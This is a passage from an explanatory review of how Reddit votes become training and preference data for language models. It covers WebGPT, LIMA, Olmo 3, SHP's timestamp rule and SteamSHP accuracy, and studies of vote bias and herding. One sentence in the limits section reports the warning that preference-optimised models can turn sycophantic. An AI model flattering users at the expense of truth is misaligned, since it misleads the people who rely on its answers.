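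The votes mattered only in the final test, where the team compared the system's answers with the highest-scoring Reddit answers. People preferred the system's answer 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Krishna and colleagues' best system had scored 23% on the same measure.

Nakano and colleagues took some care to make this comparison fair. They removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that the model could not copy answers from them. They also stripped the citations from the model's answers, since Reddit answers rarely have any. Finally, they hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions, and asked them which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would be more helpful to the person who asked.

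They still considered the comparison with Reddit answers less meaningful than the one with answers their contractors had written using the same browser, for several reasons. Readers can't easily check facts without citations, so a confident error can pass unnoticed. The model's style differed from that of Reddit users, so a judge could probably guess which answer was which. Some Reddit answers relied on links that the judges were told not to open. People also go to r/explainlikeimfive for simple, original explanations, but the team did not want its judges to use that as a criterion. Finally, many questions there receive only a few low-effort answers, and the highest-scoring of these still became the reference.

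Length may also have influenced the judges. The labellers in the 2020 summarisation study tended to favour longer summaries. That study included an adjustment for length, which the 69% figure lacks.

The system's answers beat the contractors' own answers 56% of the time. The Bradley-Terry calculation used for the TL;DR summaries gives a rough estimate of how the contractors would have done against Reddit. The system's reward advantage is about 0.80 over the top-voted answers and 0.24 over the contractors' answers, so the contractors would lead the top-voted answers by 0.56 and win about 64% of the time. The estimate is rough because the two results come from different judges with different instructions. It suggests that a paid person with a browser and about 15 minutes could also have beaten the top-voted answer more often than not. Much of the system's success may therefore reflect how little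 effort went into some of the Reddit answers.

### When the top answer is a joke

A highly upvoted reply can also serve as an example of how a chatbot should respond. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in its initial training and needs only a few good examples to learn the right style. The researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves. The remaining 150 were stories and other creative pieces from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts.

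The researchers trusted votes on Stack Exchange much more than votes on Reddit. For Stack Exchange, they automatically took the top answer to a popular question if its score was at least 10, then discarded answers that were too short or too long, used the first person or referred to other answers. For Reddit, they started from the most upvoted posts but chose the examples by hand because, they write, "highly upvoted Reddit answers tend to be humorous or trolling". They thought Reddit was more about entertaining other users than helping them, so witty or sarcastic comments often got more votes than informative ones. They used 70 questions from r/AskReddit only to test the model, without the answers, because they did not consider the top answers reliable.

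They do not report how often a joke wins, so this is only an informed impression. It probably fits r/AskReddit better than r/explainlikeimfive, where Fan and colleagues found that nearly all the top answers addressed the question. The two subreddits have different purposes, so a high score may reflect a good joke on r/AskReddit and a clear explanation on r/explainlikeimfive.

An informative answer can still be a poor example for a chatbot to imitate. According to *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, about half the sentences in long answers do something other than answer directly, such as giving an example or background. This was true of ELI5 answers, Wikipedia passages and contractors' answers for WebGPT, so it is not specific to Reddit. Replies to other commenters and notes about edits, however, make sense only in a thread, which may be why Zhou and colleagues removed Stack Exchange answers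 that mentioned other answers.

People judged LIMA's responses as good as or better than those of GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, in 43% of cases. The study did not test a version trained without the Reddit examples, so this result is weak evidence about their effect. Selecting answers did help in a separate test on Stack Exchange, where a smaller model trained on 2,000 filtered answers scored half a point higher for helpfulness, on a six-point scale, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. The filters combined votes with rules on length and style, so the test does not isolate the effect of votes.

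### Turning threads into quiz questions

A more recent approach has a language model rewrite the thread, which removes the original wording, including the jokes and edit notes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI did this for its open models. The institute chose subreddits on academic subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turn pairs of posts and comments into multiple-choice questions in seven formats. It used the resulting dataset, Reddit-to-Flashcards, in midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its later training as an assistant.

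They tested the data in a short training run on 10 billion tokens, half of them flashcards, and compared it with a run on the same amount of ordinary web text. The scores below are from standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Web text only | With Reddit flashcards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| ARC | Multiple-choice school science | 78.1 | 80.7 |
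| GenQA | Questions that require a written answer | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| Minerva | Harder mathematics problems | 6.1 | 4.5 |

The flashcards helped with multiple-choice questions and slightly hurt performance on questions where the model had to write the answer itself. This makes it hard to know how much the model learned from Reddit's content and how much from practising the format. Another of the team's tests suggests that the format mattered. Question-and-answer pairs that another group had generated from ordinary web pages raised scores on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology by 1.9 points, compared with just over 2 points for the flashcards. The baselines in the two tests differed somewhat, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

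This rewriting removes nearly all the information in the votes. Ettinger and colleagues describe selecting material by subreddit, not by score. Even if a developer used scores to choose which comments to rewrite, the finished question would have one correct option and several wrong ones, and would not show how many people had upvoted the original comment or what they thought of the other replies. GPT-4o mini also determines which option is marked correct. If the comment was wrong, the question may repeat the error in the neutral wording of an exam, without the replies that might have corrected it.

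Another part of the same project imitates the style of r/explainlikeimfive without using any Reddit text. To train Olmo 3 on long documents, the team had an earlier Olmo model write exercises in 12 formats based on scientific papers, and one format was an explanation in the style of that subreddit.

### Losing the public copy

The standard public version of ELI5 no longer works. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ELI5* describes the dataset as defunct because of Reddit's new terms for API access. The dataset was vulnerable because the Hugging Face download script rebuilt the threads from files held by Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit, instead of fetching a finished copy. Archive Team, a group that preserves websites, records that Reddit announced the new terms on April 18, 2023 and cut off Pushshift's collection on May 1. The download still worked for a while, according to a user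 in *The dataset is still avbl to download with load_dataset*, but a later reply in the same discussion says it now fails with an error.

Unofficial copies of Fan and colleagues' dataset remain. One on Hugging Face has 272,634 training questions and 1,507 validation questions, the same as the KILT version. According to Hugging Face, the defunct release had the same number of training questions but 9,812 validation questions. It also included more than 230,000 training questions from r/askscience and r/AskHistorians, which were not part of the original dataset. The 2019 paper reports 237,000 training questions. Two papers that say they used ELI5 may therefore have used different questions, and there is no longer a standard release to check them against.

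A researcher could try to rebuild the dataset from another archive, such as the one described in Context7's *Arctic Shift*, which covers Reddit posts and comments back to 2005. But votes and deletions continue after a thread is posted, so a different answer may have the highest score in an archive that recorded the thread at another time. The reference answer would then change, along with every ROUGE score that depends on it. The web pages are easier to recover because Fan and colleagues published the Common Crawl identifier of each one. The loss also affects much of the later work less. OpenAI released its WebGPT comparisons as a separate dataset, and anyone who has a copy can train on the contractors' judgments without Reddit's scores.

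## How are votes turned into preference pairs?

Any two answers to the same question can form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as preferred, so a thread with ten answers can yield 45 pairs. But a comment posted ten minutes after the question has had longer to collect votes than one posted the next morning, so its higher score may reflect only the extra time.

### How much timing matters

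In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much timing helps to predict scores. They trained a separate model for each of 13 subreddits to predict a comment's net votes, then checked how often the model put two randomly chosen comments in the right order. Given only the comments' text, the models ordered 61.7% of pairs correctly on average, where chance is 50%. Adding the post's title raised this to 66.1%, and adding the time raised it to 73.9%. In r/AskWomen, adding the time raised accuracy from 66.3% to 80.8%.

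These figures do not isolate the advantage of posting early within one thread. The two comments could come from different posts, so timing may also have helped the models recognise busy periods. However, the team had already excluded comments made more than a day after the post, which are the most likely to arrive too late for votes.

### An earlier answer: matching replies in time

In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020), Gao and colleagues trained DialogRPT, a set of models built on GPT-2, to predict which of two replies would attract more upvotes or more follow-up replies. They wanted chatbots to give more engaging replies. Of their 133 million training pairs, 40.7 million came from votes. The two replies in a pair had to respond to the same message, appear within an hour of each other and differ in score by more than a set threshold.

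The one-hour limit reduces the older reply's advantage but does not remove it. If a thread gets most of its readers in the first few hours, a 50-minute head start can still matter a good deal. DialogRPT picked the higher-scoring reply in 68.3% of the vote-based pairs it had not seen. Gao and colleagues separately checked how well its rankings matched human judges' preferences, since a model can predict votes well without identifying the reply people would choose.

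### How SHP's creators chose their data

Engaging replies are not always helpful, and the Stanford team behind SHP wanted votes that reflected helpfulness. It therefore chose 18 subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers each, where posts usually ask a question or give an instruction and members value responses for being helpful. Answers also had to have some objective basis and not rest entirely on personal experience. The team says r/askscience qualifies, for example, but r/AskAmericans does not. The chosen subreddits include r/AskCulinary and r/legaladvice. The objectivity requirement fits less well for two others, r/AskScienceFiction, where members answer questions about fictional worlds, and r/changemyview, where commenters try to argue a poster out of an opinion.

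Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than a subreddit's top 1,000 posts, so the team started from those and used Reddit's search function to find the 25 posts most similar to each. This gave up to 7,500 different posts per subreddit. The data therefore over-represents popular questions and questions similar to them.

A post qualified if it was a text post rather than a link, was written before 2023, had a score of at least 10 and was not marked as adult content. The team dropped edited posts, presumably because early commenters might have answered a different version of the question. It also dropped posts and comments by moderators and by users who had deleted their accounts, as well as comments by the post's own author. Each remaining comment needed a score of at least 2. The team edited the text only lightly, expanding abbreviations such as "CMV" and removing the URLs behind links.

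The team collected no more than 50 comments per post, because a few huge threads would otherwise have dominated the data. Fifty comments can form 1,225 pairs, but few threads come close to that number once the other conditions apply. Four subreddits, r/AskEngineers, r/AskCulinary, r/AskBaking and r/changemyview, supply 53% of the resulting 385,563 pairs, while the five smallest together supply less than 5%. The team split the data by post, with 90% of posts for training and 5% each for validation and testing, so no thread appears in more than one portion.

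Because the minimum score is 2, even the losing comment has more upvotes than downvotes, so the dataset compares answers that voters liked with answers that they liked more. The losing comment in the raspberry thread has a score of 166, although it only jokes about stains on a dress and gives no help with taking raspberries apart. Such pairs include few answers that readers rejected, so they are probably poor training data for a reward model that has to score a language model's worst output.

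### Which comment has to come first?

The last condition, the timestamp rule, is meant to account for the advantage older comments have. The team reasons that if a comment was posted after another and still has a higher score, people probably prefer it. If the higher-scoring comment was posted first, its lead might be due to greater visibility, so the pair isn't evidence of a preference.

The dataset's description on Hugging Face contradicts itself on this rule. According to the introduction, the preferred comment is the later one. The seconds_difference field is consistent with this, since it is defined as the number of seconds by which the preferred comment followed the other and is never negative. But the selection criteria require the preferred comment to be "written no later than" the other.

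Individual records show that the criterion should read "no earlier than". The description of SHP-2, a larger successor that the Stanford team released with the same contradiction, includes the raspberry record with its timestamps and scores. The comment about Pectinex, with a score of 340, appeared two seconds after the comment about stains, and the label marks it as preferred. In a record from Stack Exchange, the preferred answer arrived 23,048 seconds (about 6.4 hours) after the other. Later users have understood the criterion this way. For example, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the preferred comment as the one written after the other.

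### A worked example

Suppose a question receives four comments on the same day. Comment A appears at 09:00 and scores 120, B appears at 09:30 and scores 45, C appears at 11:00 and scores 80, and D appears at 14:00 and scores 3. The four comments form six pairs.

| Pair | Higher score | Later comment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A (120 to 45) | B | Dropped |
| A and C | A (120 to 80) | C | Dropped |
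| A and D | A (120 to 3) | D | Dropped |
| B and C | C (80 to 45) | C | Kept, with C preferred |
| B and D | B (45 to 3) | D | Dropped |
| C and D | C (80 to 3) | D | Dropped |

Only C over B survives, with a score ratio of 80/45, or 1.78.

The rule discards every pair that includes A, even though A has the highest score and may well be the best answer. The oldest comment in a thread can appear in SHP only as a loser and the newest only as a winner, so a comment that is both the oldest and the most popular never appears. D is also dropped, though its score of 3 might be low because readers were unimpressed or only because few were still reading by mid-afternoon.

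DialogRPT's one-hour limit would instead yield one pair from this thread, A over B, because only those two appeared within an hour of each other. This assumes that a gap of 75 exceeded the threshold. SHP rejects that pair because A appeared 30 minutes before B. A dataset built from the mistaken criterion would contain only the five pairs that SHP drops.

### What the rule removes and what it leaves

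The reasoning behind the rule is easier to check as a formula:

net votes = exposure × approval

Net votes are the score minus the author's automatic vote, exposure is the number of people who could see and vote on the comment, and approval is the average net vote per person exposed. In the example, C has 79 net votes and B has 44. If C's exposure was no greater than B's, C's approval must be higher. The timestamp rule assumes that a later comment had no more exposure than an earlier one, which would be true if exposure depended only on age.

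But Reddit's ranking also affects how many people see a comment. Suppose B sits halfway down the page, where 400 people see it, and its 44 net votes equal 11% of its viewers. C gets a few quick upvotes and moves near the top just before the thread becomes popular, so 1,000 people see it. Its 79 net votes equal only 7.9% of its viewers, yet the rule still marks C as preferred. Herding could widen the score gap further if voters follow the score they can already see.

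Later writers can also read the earlier answers and borrow from them. C's author might take B's explanation, correct a mistake and add an example. C could then be more helpful than B, and the label would be right. But later comments that win may often correct or build on others, whereas a chatbot usually has no earlier answers to improve on.

The rule also makes the later comment the winner in every pair, except when both were posted in the same second, so any feature that tends to come with lateness also tends to come with winning. A program could predict nearly every label from the timestamps alone. Reward models normally see only the text, but the text can contain clues to the order, such as a reference to what others have said. Longer answers may also arrive later on average because they take more time to write. The LitBench paper, which presents a dataset of Reddit stories, has since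 tested the rule on fiction.

One thread can produce many pairs, and they are not independent. A late comment that outscores 20 earlier ones wins 20 pairs. If it owes its score to luck or to a good position on the page, the dataset repeats the same error 20 times. The Stanford team warns that a model can easily overfit because it sees the same comment many times. The team recommends fewer passes through the data and suggests limiting how many pairs come from each post.

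### How well can a model predict the labels?

The Stanford NLP team trained two reward models, *SteamSHP-XL* and *SteamSHP-Large*. Both are versions of Google's open model FLAN-T5, with 3 billion and 780 million parameters respectively, trained on SHP and the helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Each model takes a post and two responses, then outputs A or B. To score a single response, the user puts a full stop in place of response B and takes the probability that the model outputs A. Ranking responses by these separate scores lowers SteamSHP-XL's accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points.

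The two models can pick different replies, as in the team's own example. Someone who received 50 pounds of limes instead of 5 asks what to do with them. One reply suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities, and the other is "Lime marmalade lol". SteamSHP-XL picks the first reply and SteamSHP-Large the second.

On held-out pairs, SteamSHP-XL picked the labelled winner 72.8% of the time and SteamSHP-Large 72.0%. The test excluded about a tenth of the pairs because they would not fit into 500 tokens. Stanford NLP describes the results as unweighted averages across domains, but the unweighted average of SteamSHP-XL's figures for the 18 subreddits and Anthropic's data is 73.9%. Weighting each figure by its number of test pairs gives 72.8%, so larger subreddits appear to count for more in the reported result.

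| Subreddit | All pairs | Test pairs | SteamSHP-XL accuracy | SteamSHP-Large accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskEngineers | 62,888 | 2,638 | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| r/AskCulinary | 50,367 | 2,563 | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| r/AskBaking | 47,647 | 1,544 | 67.4% | 66.6% |
| r/changemyview | 41,646 | 1,836 | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| r/AskAcademia | 35,253 | 1,708 | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 32,945 | 1,987 | 72.8% | 72.7% |
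| r/legaladvice | 23,287 | 1,011 | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| r/explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 1,070 | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| r/askscience | 15,192 | 977 | 71.1% | 69.3% |
| r/askphilosophy | 11,592 | 677 | 69.1% | 68.4% |
| r/AskHR | 9,331 | 395 | 77.4% | 75.1% |
| r/AskPhysics | 8,360 | 587 | 80.0% | 78.9% |
| r/AskDocs | 7,219 | 455 | 72.1% | 69.2% |
| r/AskAnthropology | 4,381 | 268 | 75.9% | 79.3% |
| r/AskVet | 3,694 | 224 | 77.4% | 77.0% |
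| r/AskHistorians | 3,541 | 164 | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| r/askcarguys | 3,503 | 117 | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| r/AskSocialScience | 3,041 | 188 | 73.1% | 82.3% |

The Stanford team reports a range of roughly 65% to 80% across subreddits. Some of this variation is chance. On r/AskSocialScience, which has only 188 test pairs, the smaller model beats the larger one by nine points. The 13-point gap between r/legaladvice and r/AskBaking is harder to attribute to chance, because each has more than 1,000 test pairs.

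SteamSHP was trained on pairs from all of these subreddits. The team warns that a model trained on one subreddit, such as r/AskCulinary, will do poorly on an unrelated one, such as r/askcarguys, but gives no figures for the drop.

### Training on fewer pairs

SteamSHP-XL was trained on 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples. From SHP, its developers kept only pairs in which the winner's score was at least twice the loser's, and took at most five pairs from any post. They found that this smaller set, with its stronger signal, gave better results than the full one. In a separate r/AskCulinary test, a model trained on pairs filtered the same way did better on test pairs with score ratios below 3.5 and no worse on the rest. Because both filters were applied together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

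Pairs with large score ratios are also easier to predict, so a single accuracy figure depends partly on how many of them the test contains. The team therefore recommends plotting accuracy against score ratio.

The score ratio is a rough measure of how strongly voters preferred one comment. Scores of 4 and 2 pass the filter with a ratio of 2. If there were no downvotes, readers gave one comment three votes and the other one vote. If each of those four votes were equally likely to go to either comment, they would split at least as unevenly as 3 to 1 in 62.5% of cases. The remaining pair in the worked example, with scores of 80 and 45, fails the filter because its ratio is only 1.78. Yet on the same assumptions, a split at least as uneven as 79 to 44 would happen by chance only about once in 500 times. A filter that also considered the number of votes would probably keep more of the informative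 pairs.

### What 72.8% accuracy measures

The test pairs are labelled the same way as the training pairs, using votes and the timestamp rule. SteamSHP-XL's accuracy of 72.8% is therefore how often it picks the higher-scoring comment in unseen pairs, which may not be the more helpful one. If voters consistently reward jokes or long answers, a model becomes more accurate by learning to favour them. A perfect judge of helpfulness could score lower than SteamSHP, because it would be marked wrong whenever the less helpful comment had the higher score.

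A way to quantify predictability comes from Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. SHP's creators ask users to cite this paper, although it appeared before the dataset did. It defines how much information a type of model, V, can extract from a text X about a label Y:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the model's average uncertainty about the label, in bits, without the text as input, and H_V(Y|X) is its average uncertainty with the text. SHP's labels are split about evenly between the two comments, so H_V(Y) is about 1 bit. If a model is right 72.8% of the time and always assigns its prediction a probability of 72.8%, H_V(Y|X) is about 0.84 bits, so the model has extracted only about 0.16 bits from the text. A model that was correctly more confident about some pairs than others would extract more at the same accuracy.

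The measure doesn't show whether the information is of the right kind. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that in a popular hate-speech dataset, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that the language model BERT could use to predict the label. A model can do well on that dataset by spotting those words and still miss hateful messages that avoid them. In SHP, a model could similarly rely on a comment's length or joking tone to predict which comment people preferred.

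The opposite mistake is to treat every hard-to-predict label as wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool for finding likely label errors, and flagged 47.8% of SHP pairs, compared with 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 3.6% of HelpSteer, another dataset with human labels. A random 48% of SHP's labels can't be reversed, because then even a model that always predicted the true preference would match only 52% of the labels, far below what SteamSHP achieves. Many of the flagged pairs are probably difficult rather than mislabeled, such as two good answers with similar scores. But the high rate is consistent with the other evidence that a comment's text explains only part of its score.

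The distinction also matters when researchers use SteamSHP to evaluate other models. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* uses SteamSHP-Large to measure how well its models have learned from SHP. A higher score shows that a model's responses more closely resemble those SteamSHP predicts will win, which is weaker evidence of progress than the preferences of people who have read them.

### SHP-2

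The later dataset, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, contains 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites, on subjects from espresso and crochet to network security. It uses the same timestamp rule and main Reddit conditions as the earlier dataset.

The conditions for Stack Exchange are looser because its moderation is stricter, and the team thought lower thresholds would give the same quality. A site needs 50,000 subscribers, a post needs a score of 5, and there is no limit on the number of answers per post. Edited posts qualify if the edit came before the answers. Scores start at 0 because authors get no automatic vote, and an answer qualifies with any score except 0. The team allowed negative scores because it reasoned that on Stack Exchange they usually indicate wrong information rather than abuse. Including them gives SHP-2 some of the bad answers that SHP lacks, but it also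 makes the score ratio less useful as a filter. For example, scores of 5 and −2 give a ratio of −2.5, which doesn't meaningfully measure the strength of the preference.

In the Stack Exchange record mentioned earlier, a reviewer asks what to say if an author wants to know who reviewed their paper. One answer, with a score of 2, says it is fine to tell the truth. The preferred answer, with a score of 5, is a story about the physicist Howard Percy Robertson, who refereed a paper by Einstein and apparently never told him. The score ratio of 2.5 would pass SteamSHP's filter, but the scores differ by only three net votes, and the lower-scored answer addresses the question more directly.

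### Limits and licence

The Stanford team warns that the preferred response in SHP is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources, except in r/AskHistorians, where moderators expect citations. It advises against using SHP to make models less harmful, because the data lacks the toxic material a model would need to learn from. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, so their votes do not represent the wider population. For SteamSHP, the team also warns that models optimised for human preferences can become sycophantic at the expense of the truth, as Anthropic had found.

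The legal position is less clear. The Stanford team collected SHP under Reddit's API terms without a written agreement. Under those terms, users own what they write, and Reddit grants only a revocable licence to copy and display it. In March 2023, the team defended its approach by pointing to other datasets taken from Reddit, including ELI5, and to Anthropic's unpublished collection of Reddit preferences. By July, the team was calling the terms it had relied on a historical version. The new terms granted no right to train machine-learning models on users' content without permission from the rights holders. The team notes that the legality of training on public data depends on the country, and takes no responsibility for what others do with the dataset. The legal position of the Stack Exchange portion is clearer, because its Creative Commons licence allows reuse with attribution as long as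 any adapted version carries the same licence.

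## What else moves a Reddit score besides the quality of the comment?

The timestamp rule adjusts for the extra time an older comment has had to collect votes. Two equally good comments can still get different scores because of who votes, what those voters have read, where each comment appears on the page and which votes come first.

### Who votes

Most people who read Reddit don't vote. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) roughly estimated that 0.25% of daily visitors vote on what they view.

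Reddit voters differ widely in how often they vote. In *Cura*, He, Gordon and colleagues (2023) studied users who had chosen to make their votes public. Their sample contains 1,966,122 votes on 518,798 posts, mostly in subreddits about politics, jokes, science and identity. Upvotes made up 74% of the votes. The most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes, and on average each voted about 55 times as often as a user in the other 90%.

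People who publish their votes may not be typical voters. The sample covers posts rather than comments, and none of its subreddits is in SHP, so the proportions in an advice forum could be quite different, though evenly spread voting there would be surprising. Each account gets one vote per comment, so a heavy voter can't settle a score alone but can influence thousands of scores. SHP's 385,563 pairs may therefore reflect the tastes of far fewer people than one might expect from so many pairs.

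He and colleagues also trained a model to predict how a particular user would vote on a post. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 65.9% for assuming that the user would agree with the majority of voters. (The test presumably weighted upvotes and downvotes equally, because always guessing "upvote" would match 74% of the raw votes.) A post's total is thus a fairly poor guide to what any one voter thinks of it.

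### Voting without reading

Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recruited 309 registered Reddit users to install a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes on the site for a year from August 2015. Participants voted on 41,540 posts, and for 73% of them they opened neither the content nor the comments first. Nearly a third of participants opened one or the other before less than 20% of their votes, and only about 17% did so before at least 80%.

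The participants volunteered in response to posts on Reddit and knew that the extension was recording them. It recorded nothing while they were signed out or browsing privately, so it may have missed some of the posts they read. The researchers say that the sample does not represent Reddit's users as a whole.

The 73% figure also applies only to posts, where a voter initially sees little more than a headline. A comment's text is usually on the page beside its voting arrows, so people who vote on a comment have probably read at least some of it. Participants cast more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts, so the figure leaves out most of their voting. Still, it does show that many people will vote on a quick impression. A comment with a strong first line may therefore benefit more than one whose useful advice comes in the fourth paragraph.

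Participants were also about four times as likely to interact with the first post in a list as with the tenth, and browsing dropped sharply after the 25th, where Reddit started a new page.

### What one random vote can do

A comment with many upvotes tends to attract more, perhaps because it is good and perhaps because people follow the votes they can see. Ordinary voting data can't easily separate these explanations, as Sinan Aral explained to MIT News. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated them by randomly manipulating the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit.

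In the 2013 *Science* paper "Social Influence Bias", artificial positive ratings made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Other users tended to correct artificial negative ratings. The paper calls this path dependence, meaning that the final rating depends partly on which ratings happened to come first.

That site listed comments by recency, so a vote changed a comment's displayed rating but not its place on the page. On Reddit, a vote can change both. Glenski and Weninger ran two experiments there between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, one program selected the newest post on Reddit and another selected the newest comment on a post that was rising in popularity. Each program then randomly upvoted, downvoted or did not vote, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the researchers recorded the final score and subtracted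 their own vote.

| Outcome, compared with no added vote | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the experiment | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Average final score after one upvote | 11.02% higher | No significant rise |
| Average final score after one downvote | 5.15% lower | 37.4% lower |
| Chance of reaching 2,000 after one upvote | 24.6% higher | Little change |
| Chance of reaching 2,000 after one downvote | Little change | 46.6% lower |

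The comment results nearly reverse those of the 2013 experiment, where upvotes had a lasting effect and users corrected downvotes. Reddit's display rules probably explain much of the difference. In a large thread, one early downvote may be enough to push a comment out of the 200 that readers see by default, and people can't correct the score of a comment they never see. An early upvote may add little because the researchers chose comments that were already likely to be visible. But they did not record each comment's position, so they could not test this explanation.

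The timing of a vote mattered more for comments than for posts. An upvote cast an hour after a comment was posted had no detectable effect on its final score, while votes on posts still affected the final score after the same delay.

### Averages and lucky comments

These percentages are easy to misread because Reddit scores are extremely skewed. At least half the posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never received any votes, while a few received thousands.

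If 99 comments score 2 and one scores 2,000, the average is about 22. If the popular comment had scored 1,000 instead, the average would fall 45%, to about 12, with no change to the other 99. The 37.4% drop in the experiment was likewise concentrated among comments that might otherwise have become popular, rather than spread evenly across all the downvoted comments. Most of them had almost no score to lose.

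Glenski and Weninger checked whether a few extreme scores explained the whole result. When they removed the top 1% of comments, downvoted comments still scored significantly lower. Tests that compare rankings instead of averages also showed a small difference for upvoted comments, so an upvote may have some effect.

The sizes of the comment groups are another reason for caution. With an equal chance of each treatment, every group should contain within a few hundred of 32,000 comments. The published groups contain 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted and 28,952 left alone. Chance alone would almost never produce differences this large, so something else affected which comments reached the final analysis. If that was related to how well the comments were scoring, the 37.4% figure could be too high or too low. The post groups are almost exactly equal, as expected.

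The comment result still matters most for preference pairs, because an extra vote on a comment can favour one answer over another, while any readers drawn by an extra vote on the post benefit all the answers in the thread. Suppose that two equally helpful comments would each have scored 100, but an early downvote lowers one score by the average 37.4%, to about 63. If the comment with 100 was posted later, SHP records it as the preferred answer, with a score ratio of 1.6. The timestamp rule can't detect the problem because neither comment's age caused it.

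### More readers or more approval?

A comment can also score higher simply because more people saw it. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, measured the size of this effect for articles on Hacker News, a forum where people share links about programming and technology. The study compared articles that entered the site's main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of being submitted. These articles were roughly equal at that point, and which page each first appeared on depended on what else was in the ranking. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

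The same thing can happen to two comments in one thread:

| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1,000 | 200 |
| Upvotes | 60 | 30 |
| Downvotes | 10 | 2 |
| Score, with the author's automatic vote | 51 | 29 |
| Net votes per reader | 5% | 14% |

A has the higher score, but B's readers approved of it nearly three times as often. If B had reached 1,000 readers at the same approval rate, it would have scored 141. Reddit's own "Best" order would also put B first, because the lower bound on its share of upvotes is about 0.80, compared with 0.76 for A. A dataset that compares scores would still label A as preferred if A was posted later.

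A researcher who has only the scores can't make this correction. Even if the researcher knows the number of readers, B's advantage might not be real. Its 200 readers might be regular members who like detailed answers, while A's 1,000 might include many visitors from Reddit's front page who rarely vote.

### When the majority's favourite loses

Even if every reader saw both comments and ignored their scores, the comment with more upvotes could be the one fewer readers prefer. Suppose 100 people read comments A and B. Sixty slightly prefer A but think both are good, so they upvote both. The other 40 like only B and upvote only B. B gets 100 upvotes and A gets 60, although 60% of the readers prefer A.

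Suppose 100 people read two comments, A and B, and vote honestly. B gets the higher score because they vote on each comment separately. If the same people worked as labellers and had to choose between the two, A would win 60 to 40. A reward model that fitted those choices exactly would give A a reward about 0.41 higher than B's, whereas training on the Reddit label would push it to give B the higher reward.

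B is arguably the better answer to show, because everyone found it acceptable and 40 people did not want to upvote A. For a chatbot with a very mixed group of users, wide approval may be more useful than a narrow majority. But this is a choice about what the chatbot should do, and a developer who treats votes as direct comparisons makes it without noticing. The example also depends on people upvoting more than one answer in a thread. Reddit allows this, and it is probably common, since about three quarters of the votes in the *Cura* sample were upvotes.

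### Does popularity still reflect quality?

Stoddard tested whether scores are still useful despite these distortions by estimating each article's quality. He defined quality as the score an article would get if the same number of randomly chosen users saw every article, without seeing any scores or comment counts.

Nobody can observe this directly, so Stoddard recorded how votes arrived over time. For about two weeks in 2014, a program checked Hacker News and several large subreddits every ten minutes and noted each article's position and new votes. The model treats the number of new votes in each interval as a random count from a Poisson distribution, which describes how often events occur around an average rate. It calculates the expected count, λ, like this:

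log λ = q + p + b₁ × age + b₂ × log(score)

Here q is the article's quality, p is the effect of its position on the page, and b₁ and b₂ measure how age and the visible score affect voting. Articles move up and down the page, so p can be separated from q by comparing how quickly the same article collects votes in different positions.

Suppose the data show that articles collect votes four times as fast in position 10 as in position 50. One article receives 20 votes in ten minutes at position 10, and another of the same age and score receives 8 in the same time at position 50. The second article would be expected to receive 32 votes at position 10, so the model assigns it a higher quality. For Reddit, Stoddard then multiplied this estimated voting rate by the article's share of upvotes minus its share of downvotes, because a post that attracts many downvotes should not count as good.

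Reddit had no true measure of quality to check the estimates against, so Stoddard tested a version of the model on MusicLab, an earlier experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. In eight versions of the site, visitors saw songs ranked by popularity, with download counts. In a ninth, they saw the songs in random order without counts. Using data from only the first eight, the model predicted the songs' relative popularity in the ninth very well, although it underestimated the total number of downloads.

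The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 in r/worldnews to 0.75 in r/todayilearned, and was 0.80 on Hacker News. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. Few mediocre articles became top posts, and few excellent ones finished with low scores. Stoddard concluded that popularity was a better guide to quality than earlier experiments had suggested.

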